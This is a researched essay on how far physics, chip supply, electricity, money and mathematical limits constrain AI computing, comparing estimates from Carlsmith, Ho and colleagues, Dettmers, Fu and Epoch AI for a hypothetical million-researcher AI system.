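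The figure in step 4 holds up fairly well. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists Nvidia's R200, which entered volume production in 2026, at about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s and roughly 2,000 watts. That is 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, which narrows the gap to the ceiling to 6.1 orders of magnitude. However, this is a peak figure for 4-bit numbers, and it counts some multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Chips also spend time and energy moving data and sometimes sit idle, so Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP/J for sustained work, which puts the gap at about 7.5 orders of magnitude.

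Step 2 is the weakest. Ten erasures would be enough only for a circuit that discarded almost no information while computing its answer, and real circuits discard a great deal. They also need more than the minimum energy for each switch, because a transistor running at Landauer's limit would often flip by accident. The figure of 3 × 10^19 is a reasonable upper limit for machines that erase information, but nobody has designed a chip that would come close to it.

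### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate a lower ceiling on energy efficiency that applies only to CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. CMOS chips represent bits by electric charge and lose nearly all of that charge's energy as heat each time a transistor switches.

The estimate begins with the transistors. Each reliable switch should take between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during each operation. A real processor also needs control circuits, so the estimate allows for 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP. At the geometric midpoint of both ranges, 300 switches at 1.7 × 10^-19 joules each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules,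 which would permit 2 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

They then add the energy needed to charge the wires between the transistors, which depends on the wires' length and the square of the voltage. A simulation that draws thousands of values from all these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers they divide by 16 and get 2.9 × 10^14, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. The estimate is uncertain by about 0.7 orders of magnitude in either direction, so the factor could easily be 40 or 1,000. For 4-bit numbers, the central estimate is about 190 times the R200's peak figure.

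Ho and colleagues may underestimate the energy a chip uses to access memory. They mostly count short wires inside the circuit that does the arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory further away. By their figures, reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, so reading a 16-bit number takes 8 × 10^-11. Multiplying that number takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, some 500 times less. A chip has to use each number it fetches hundreds of times before the arithmetic uses more energy than the fetching.

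This supports part of Dettmers's case. He argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less to improve data movement, and that memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area. He concludes that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency, although they do not say that anyone will achieve it or how long it would take. Both could be right if the remaining improvements are too difficult or expensive to make.

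### The other margins

Forethought also estimates how far developers could increase effective compute by using more energy and better software.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips of the present kind | About 2 | Physics of transistors and wires, with judgement about how well engineers can optimise them |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | About 6, including the 2 above | Physics, except for the ten erasures per FLOP |
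| Energy captured on Earth | About 5 | Physics for the supply of sunlight, judgement for AI's share of it |
| All the energy of the Sun | A further 9 | Physics for the Sun's output, with no account of how to build the collectors |
| Software | About 12 | Mostly judgement |

Forethought's figure for energy on Earth, a factor of 300,000, combines two increases. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and it supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also supposes that solar power could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. No law of physics forbids these increases, but even if the 3,000-fold increase applies only to electricity, ordinary solar panels would have to cover about half of the Earth's surface, counting the oceans. How much power AI companies can obtain this decade is a far more practical question.

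The software estimate starts from human learning. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, about what a brain would do in 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s. It puts training GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP, which it extrapolated from earlier models before any model of that name existed. If each operation is equally useful in both, a person learns with five orders of magnitude less computation. Forethought then adds four to ten more orders, an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best way for a brain to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

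Some evidence supports the first five orders of magnitude, although they depend on an uncertain figure for the brain. Nobody has a working example or a proof for the rest. Forethought's total of 23 orders consists of 12 for software, 6 for chips and 5 for energy, so more than half of it comes from software, the least certain estimate.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because anyone who knows the output can work out the input. In principle, such an operation has no minimum energy requirement.

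An AND gate loses information, but a reversible gate can do the same job. The Toffoli gate has three input bits and three output bits. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate erases nothing because its output still includes both of those bits.

However, a long calculation built this way fills the memory with leftover bits, and erasing them would use the energy that the gates had saved. Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. In his method, the computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until the leftovers are gone. Any computation can therefore be done reversibly, so Landauer's principle sets no lower limit on the energy that a computation needs.

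In practice, reversible machines need extra memory and steps, and their circuits usually have to switch slowly to avoid wasting energy. They also make errors, and removing an error means erasing information. When Markov wrote in 2014, experimenters had built superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's limit, but these worked at four kelvin and did not seem to scale. He also noted that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them, where reversible logic saves nothing. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate. Such designs are physically possible, so 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J is not a ceiling for every computer, but nobody has set out the steps for building a large, fast and affordable reversible computer.

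### The brain as an existence proof

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a chip to match the 20-watt brain at its cognitive tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith used four methods and consulted more than 30 experts.

The method he trusts most starts with the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

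Another method starts with software that partly imitates a part of the nervous system, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales its computation up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, because nobody knows exactly what those parts do or how typical they are. A third method uses Landauer's limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, which suggests an upper bound on its computation. Carlsmith only briefly discusses the last method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

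Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He warns that the evidence is inconclusive, that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. Neuroscientists have known the wiring of a worm with only 302 nerve cells since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

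If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, only twice the R200's peak. Across Carlsmith's whole range, the brain could be anywhere from 50 times less efficient to 200 times more efficient than that peak. Sharma starts from a higher range for the brain, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and compares it with what chips sustain in practice. He concludes that the brain is still 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient.

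The brain shows that human-level ability is physically possible at low power, but not that engineers can build a machine that has it. Carlsmith's figures apply only if someone already has the right software, enough memory and fast enough connections. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. The brain also doesn't show that a mind much more able than a person's is possible, because no such mind has been observed.

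### Are brains or machines near a limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that human brains are far from the limits of physical possibility and that machines "could get near those limits". They also think the laws of physics allow minds that work tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster.

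They argue that machines could think much faster than people because transistors switch billions of times per second, while even fast nerve cells fire only about a hundred times. If a machine needed a thousand switches in sequence to do the work of one nerve signal, it could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They consider a thousand a generous allowance, though they acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for what it takes to simulate whether a nerve cell fires.

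This is a reasonable argument that much faster thought is physically possible, but it leaves out energy and distance. On Carlsmith's central figure, one mind at 10,000 times human speed needs 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 400 kilowatts at the R200's peak efficiency. At that speed, a nerve cell's response time falls from a hundredth of a second to a millionth. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the parts of the mind would have to sit fairly close together. Neither is impossible. However, "near those limits" is a much stronger claim than 10,000 times human speed, since chips are six orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit and more than thirty below Lloyd's. Yudkowsky and Soares do not name the steps that would close either gap.

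Dettmers thinks human intelligence has already reached a physical limit. An animal's food supply limits how many nerve cells it can support, and people grew larger brains because cooking gave them more energy from their food. He argues that a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and that her gut could not absorb enough nutrients if both were any bigger. He adds that digital computing is close to the same limits.

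Even if Dettmers is right about pregnancy, the limit comes from human digestion. It may explain why people did not evolve larger brains, but a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain. His claim about digital computing therefore needs separate evidence, and his argument about moving data supports it much better than the comparison with pregnancy does.

In an earlier forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, he gave a different reason to doubt that chips can match the brain. He wrote that the brain packs its computation far more densely than any classical computer ever will, because silicon built that way would overheat and nobody could manufacture it. This limit would matter for an artificial mind that had to fit inside a skull, but a data centre can spread the same work over a whole building, with longer delays between its parts.

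### What the ceilings mean for claims A and B

If each of claim A's million researchers needs as much computation as a brain, running them all at 50 times human speed takes 50 million times as much computing power as one brain. The table shows how much electrical power that would take at four levels of efficiency, excluding cooling and other overheads.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Total FLOP/s | Sustained work today (10^12 FLOP/J) | R200 at its peak (2.5 × 10^13) | Limit for CMOS (4.7 × 10^15) | Landauer's limit (3 × 10^19) |
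| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^20 | 500 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 0.1 megawatts | 17 watts |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^22 | 50 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts | 11 megawatts | 1.7 kilowatts |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^24 | 5,000 gigawatts | 200 gigawatts | 1.1 gigawatts | 170 kilowatts |

Physical limits do not rule out claim A. If chips reached the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the researchers would need only about a gigawatt, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, even at the top of Carlsmith's range. The speed of light is not an obstacle either, because a signal can travel about 60 kilometres in the time a nerve cell sped up 50 times would take to fire once. With current chips, the power required depends heavily on how much computation it takes to match the brain. It ranges from 20 megawatts, which a modest data centre can supply, to 5,000 gigawatts, which is more than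 the world's average electricity use. Whether anyone can build a large enough data centre soon depends on the supply of chips, memory and power.

The same ceilings help very little in judging claim B. They limit how many operations a machine can perform, while claim B is that better software will need a million times fewer operations for the same job. If the job is training, the brain offers some support for the claim. On Forethought's figures, a millionfold gain would cut a training run from 10^29 FLOP to 10^23, and human learning at 10^24 shows that five of those six orders of magnitude are possible. The brain is no evidence for a millionfold gain in running the researchers in claim A. If they already need only as much computation as a brain, that gain would leave each of them working with a millionth of it, and nothing known to exist thinks with so little computation. Physics does not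 rule out claim B in either form, but it can't tell us whether software could improve that much within a year.

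## What chips, memory and electricity allow over the next ten years

Physics allows claim A, in which one data centre runs a million AI researchers at 50 times human speed. Whether anyone could run them by 2036 depends on how much computing power industry can supply. Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that chips have almost stopped improving. Dan Fu replied within a week in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California San Diego and works for the cloud company Together AI on kernels, the small programs that carry out a GPU's calculations.

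Dettmers reaches his forecast in four steps.

1. Moving data costs more than computing on it, and smaller transistors do much more for computing than for movement.
2. GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. The gains since then came from features that engineers can add only once.
3. In every field, linear progress needs exponentially growing resources.
4. Better GPUs used to cover that growth. Now developers have to cover it with money, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

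### Memory and idle chips

A processor has several levels of small on-chip memory, called caches. They are all made with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because data has further to travel. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to use it.

Memory speed limits how fast a chip can run a language model for a single user. The model produces text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter in use from memory, and it does only about two operations with each. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters about 48 times a second and produce at most 48 tokens a second for that user. The arithmetic for those tokens uses about a third of one percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

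Operators use chips more efficiently by serving many users together, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each user. But the chip must also store each conversation's intermediate results, called the key-value cache, and these caches fill up its memory. Operators therefore spread large models over many chips. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gives 320 GPUs as the smallest unit for generating text, as a discussion in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out. Dettmers calls moving these caches one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

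Fu thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of this idle capacity. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 percent utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. For chips that run finished models, utilisation is often below 10 percent.

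Chips sit idle largely because data reaches them too slowly, so Fu's figures support Dettmers's first step even though they count against his conclusion. Raising utilisation in training from Fu's 20 percent to 100 would multiply output by five, and no real system reaches 100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so even the full gain would equal only about one year of growth. The possible gain is larger for running models, up to a factor of 20 if utilisation starts at 5 percent.

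Engineers seem able to get more speed from existing chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how fast DeepSeek V4 ran on the day of its release and over the following weeks. They report significant improvements in too short a time for new chips to explain them. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the firm's founder argues that tuning the model, the kernels and the chip together can combine separate twofold gains into a hundredfold one. His claim deserves less weight than the measurements, because it would take almost seven independent doublings and he made it in an interview for an investor's podcast.

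In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI scaling*, its running list of findings, that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. If memory were falling further behind computing power, as Dettmers's first step suggests, the amount of work per unit should have fallen.

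### Features that engineers can add only once

Numerical precision is the best example of the second step. Chips once trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers, then with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and the latest also handle 4-bit. Each halving lets the same memory hold and deliver twice as many numbers, and reduces the computation needed for each multiplication. Dettmers also lists tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. He concludes from his own research on number formats that any further change will trade speed against memory.

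Dettmers is right that the gains from lowering precision will run out, since there are only two halvings between four bits and one. But his claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips have historically provided about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a gain in energy efficiency of roughly 40 percent a year. Some of these gains came from features that Dettmers calls one-off, so the trends alone can't show that the improvement will last.

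Nvidia's R200 is a better test, because its predecessor, the B200, could already use 4-bit numbers. Nvidia lists the R200's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200. The R200 also draws roughly twice the power, so the gain per watt is about 40 percent. Dettmers allowed for faster HBM but still thought GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. Nearly tripling the bandwidth in one generation is a meaningful improvement. How the chip performs in large installations is less clear, because according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had only recently begun shipping this generation and had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026.

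Dettmers similarly considers the transformer close to physically optimal. In the basic design, attention compares every piece of text with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the work. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long four models take to start answering as their input gets longer. The delay grew with the square of the input length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appears to have avoided a large inefficiency of the basic design.

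### Who pays for exponential growth

Dettmers gives two reasons for his third step. Physical resources take up space and interfere with each other when gathered in one place. Ideas also overlap, so in a mature field most new ones refine old ones and add less each time. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have ruled out theories without explaining dark matter. He accepts that larger training runs produce better models, but argues that developers used to get steady progress at a roughly steady cost, because GPUs improved exponentially, and that they now face exponential costs.

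Dettmers's account doesn't quite fit the history, because spending was already growing exponentially. Epoch AI finds that the largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, while computing per dollar has risen by about 30 percent a year. On those figures, about two-thirds of the growth in computing, measured in doublings, came from higher spending. Dettmers is right that spending cannot rise this fast for long, but growth in computing has depended on it for longer than he suggests.

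Fu's last point is that a newly released model reflects hardware from a year or more earlier, because a company that buys chips has to install them, train a model for months and then test it. In December 2025 the largest clusters of new GPUs had not yet affected any released model. So even if Google's Gemini marked a plateau, as Dettmers had suggested it might, that would be weak evidence about the new chips.

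In January 2026, the two men discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast, and agreed on more than the essays' titles suggest. Both recommended AI agents for practical work, and Dettmers warned that people who don't use them will be left behind.

### Epoch's 2024 study and its successors

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. By comparison, the number of mobile phones at most doubled each year in the 1980s. The report considered four constraints: electricity, chip production, training data and communication delays.

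Electricity and chips were the tightest constraints. As The Decoder reported, Epoch expected a single site to have 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run by 2030, and a group of distant sites to have 2 to 45 gigawatts. It expected factories to supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that, under all the constraints combined, runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible.

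Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's figure is 400 times larger. At fourfold growth a year, training runs would reach it in late 2029, so the forecast was on schedule as of Grok 4. Nobody has published a reliable estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, and Epoch has little data on such models after early 2025.

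In a later survey of 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the power and cost of the leading machines had doubled every year. If that trend continued, the leading machine in 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, jointly estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. That is well above the 2024 range for a single site, partly because companies have begun to build larger sites than anyone had announced in 2024.

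### Chip factories

Only a few companies can make the parts of an AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory in a single package. A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished chip, and a new factory takes years to build and equip. The 2024 study named packaging and HBM as the most likely to run short.

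The supply of AI chips has grown quickly so far. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, the world total will pass the equivalent of 100 million H100s during 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

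This growth depends on access to the best factories. American export controls keep China from buying the most advanced chips and the tools to make them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

### Delay in very large training runs

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of text, compute how every parameter should change, and exchange the results so that they all begin the next step with the same parameters. Each step has a minimum duration because the layers have to run in order and signals take time to travel between chips.

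Suppose each training step takes at least one second. A run of 120 days lasts about ten million seconds, so it can have at most about ten million steps, however many chips it uses. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model very little. Epoch calls the resulting limit the latency wall. Developers can raise it with faster connections or a model with fewer layers, though the speed of light sets a minimum delay for any distance.

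Long distances between sites need not rule out large training runs. In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. The researchers in claim A would mostly avoid the problem of distance, because copies of a finished model need not exchange parameters. Only chips running the same copy need fast connections between them.

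### Electricity

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The GPUs account for about 40 percent of that electricity. The rest goes to other processors, networks, cooling and losses.

The largest AI data centre in operation is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

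Connecting a large AI data centre to the grid can require new power lines and substations, and often new power stations, which utilities take years to build. Data centre companies can instead pay more to install their own gas turbines, or solar panels and batteries. Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is therefore less of a bottleneck than most people think. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand.

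Construction also takes longer as sites grow. The first Colossus took 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as normal for a very large data centre, and four to five for Hyperion, which Meta is building. With lead times this long, a company has to commit tens of billions of dollars before it has seen the results of its previous expansion. Epoch AI (2025) later found that builders can reach a gigawatt in two years or less, so lead times may be nearer the lower end of these estimates. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

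### Money

Amazon built a data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, for about $35 billion. It has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and computing power equivalent to 700,000 H100 chips. At that rate, a gigawatt of AI computing costs around $32 billion, most of it for chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to the Financial Times. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 percent of the world economy.

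Frontier developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, and within five years they use about 80 percent of the total. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

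Epoch and Dettmers, in his fourth step, both argue that cost will end the current rate of growth in computing power. They disagree about when this will happen and what will follow. Epoch expects the slowdown within a few years but sees no reason for a "wall" in 2029, because a constant budget still buys more and better chips every year. Money is a bottleneck in the sense used in these comparisons, since a large enough return on AI would remove the constraint.

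Dettmers also warns that computing hardware could turn from an asset into a liability. If small companies match the leaders through better software, or if customers can run open models cheaply on other chips, investors may stop paying for ever larger data centres. This had not happened by late 2026. In May Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year.

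### Dettmers's forecast so far

Dettmers's forecast has not yet failed, because one to two years from December 2025 is December 2026 to December 2027. The evidence for its supporting claims is mixed. Computing capacity grew through 2026 at about the same rate as in 2025. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown in chip sales, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia's new chip greatly increased memory bandwidth, and capacity to run agents grew faster than raw arithmetic capacity. These results make it unlikely that GPUs had stopped improving when Dettmers wrote.

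AI models also scored much higher on many tests in 2026 than a year earlier. This counts against a plateau in AI progress, but it doesn't refute a claim about hardware, because developers improved their software and training methods at the same time. To separate those improvements from the effect of hardware, one would need to know how much computation went into each new model, and the companies don't publish that. A commenter in the forum thread *mp's Shortform* expects training runs to grow another 100- to 400-fold by 2029 to 2031 before growth slows. This forecast roughly matches Epoch's 2024 study, and the planned data centres support it better than they support a halt in 2027.

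### How much power claim A would need

On Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, claim A needs 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which would take 50 gigawatts at 10^12 useful FLOP per joule. Claim A is invented, so this result comes from combining published figures and not from any one source. That efficiency assumes the newest chips. If GPUs take 40 percent of a site's power, a site full of R200s reaches a peak of 10^13 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, or 10^12 at 10 percent utilisation. Older equipment is much less efficient. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 powered the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which gives a peak of 9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers. At Fu's 20 percent utilisation, claim A would need about 280 gigawatts of such equipment.

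Fifty gigawatts is about 53 times the capacity of Colossus 2 and more than all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. A site that size would cost $1.6 trillion at New Carlisle's prices. If the record for power at one site keeps doubling every ten months, and efficiency keeps rising by 40 percent a year, a single site could run the system in claim A by early 2030. It would then draw about 16 gigawatts and cost about $500 billion. If Dettmers is right and efficiency stays where it is, the site would need 50 gigawatts, and the same trend in power would not produce a site that large until the middle of 2031.

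The uncertainty about the brain still matters far more than any of this. Across Carlsmith's range, the power estimate runs from half a gigawatt, less than Colossus 2 has, to 5,000 gigawatts.

A second calculation starts from the energy that current models use rather than from the brain. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including cooling and idle machines. Epoch AI estimates less precisely that a chatbot query uses less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds, which takes about 10,000 joules. Google didn't say how long its answers were. If a typical answer has 500 tokens, each token takes about 1.7 joules on Google's figure and at most 20 on Epoch's.

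The remaining assumption is that a second of human thought corresponds to ten tokens. People speak at about three tokens per second, so ten allows for some thoughts they don't say aloud. Claim A then requires 500 million tokens per second, which takes between 0.9 and 10 gigawatts. In October 2025, Google said its services were already handling more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 500 million per second, although it counted the text its models read as well as what they wrote.

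| Starting point | Power with the newest chips or measured models | Power in 2036 if efficiency rises 40 percent a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.5 gigawatts | 0.02 gigawatts |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 50 gigawatts | 1.7 gigawatts |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 5,000 gigawatts | 170 gigawatts |
| Google's energy per prompt | 0.9 gigawatts | 0.03 gigawatts |
| Epoch's upper figure per query | 10 gigawatts | 0.3 gigawatts |

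These energy figures don't account for the speed required. Each researcher would have to produce 500 tokens per second, faster than most large models run today. The chips must read a researcher's entire key-value cache for every token, so a cache of 10 gigabytes (an assumed size) would mean reading 5 terabytes per second per researcher. One R200 could serve about four researchers at that rate, so a million would need some 230,000 chips and a little over a gigawatt for this reading alone. The arithmetic would need far fewer chips, which is the imbalance Dettmers describes in his first step.

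The token calculation gives a more reliable estimate of the power than the calculation based on the brain. It rests on machines that companies already run, and its weakest assumptions, the length of an answer and the speed of thought, are each probably wrong by a factor of about ten. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000, and a machine need not work like a brain. But the token figures describe today's chatbots answering ordinary questions. A model that could do a researcher's whole job might be larger or need to produce many more tokens for each useful idea. If it needed 100 times the energy, claim A would take 90 to 1,000 gigawatts with present equipment and still take 3 to 35 gigawatts in 2036.

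## What mathematical limits on computing, learning and prediction rule out

If mathematicians have proved that no program can do a certain job, neither a 50-gigawatt data centre nor Lloyd's one-kilogram computer can do it. But when people use such proofs to argue against superintelligence, they often apply them to jobs that the theorems don't cover. Some of the best-known limits are also unproved conjectures.

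### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to build another program, D. It takes the text of any program, runs H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
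3. Give D its own text. Whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

Henry Rice later extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do, including whether two programs always produce the same output. Both theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program. The question can still be answered for some particular programs, and it is a mistake to conclude otherwise from the theorems. A loop that counts to ten, for example, obviously stops. Microsoft researchers built a tool, Terminator, that proves that much of the code in device drivers stops, and it can return no answer for the cases it cannot settle.

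*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, makes a similar leap. It correctly shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. It doesn't follow that nobody can contain a particular AI, because its operators could refuse to run any program they cannot verify. The same reasoning applies to claim B, in which AI researchers make their software a million times more efficient. No test can tell, for every possible rewrite of a program, whether it still does the original job. But the researchers can use only rewrites they can check, as compiler writers do, although they would miss some good ones.

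Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 does not show that human minds must surpass any machine, although John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that it does. Gödel proved that if a program can list a set of axioms, and the axioms are consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see that some of these statements are true. But a person can see this only by knowing that the axioms are consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a mind.

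### Hard in the worst case

Many problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n³. The class NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. One NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks for a way to set a list of true-or-false variables so that every clause in a formula holds. Checking an answer is easy, but finding one by trial and error is hard because 100 variables allow about 10^30 combinations and each further variable doubles the number.

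A fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Proposed proofs tend to make an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms, as Allender and Williams (2025) found when they examined one in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*.

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every SAT formula exactly in a polynomial number of steps. Algorithms could still solve most of the formulas people care about, and engineers use such programs daily to check chips and software. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives examples with millions of variables and clauses. It also cites the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. This problem is at least as hard as SAT in the worst case, yet researchers have found the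 shortest tour for 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also come within 0.05 percent of the optimum for a world tour of 1.9 million cities.

Even a proven worst-case bound may not matter in practice. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without any unproven assumption, that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Computers have still beaten the best human players on the ordinary board since 1997, because beating people doesn't require perfect play.

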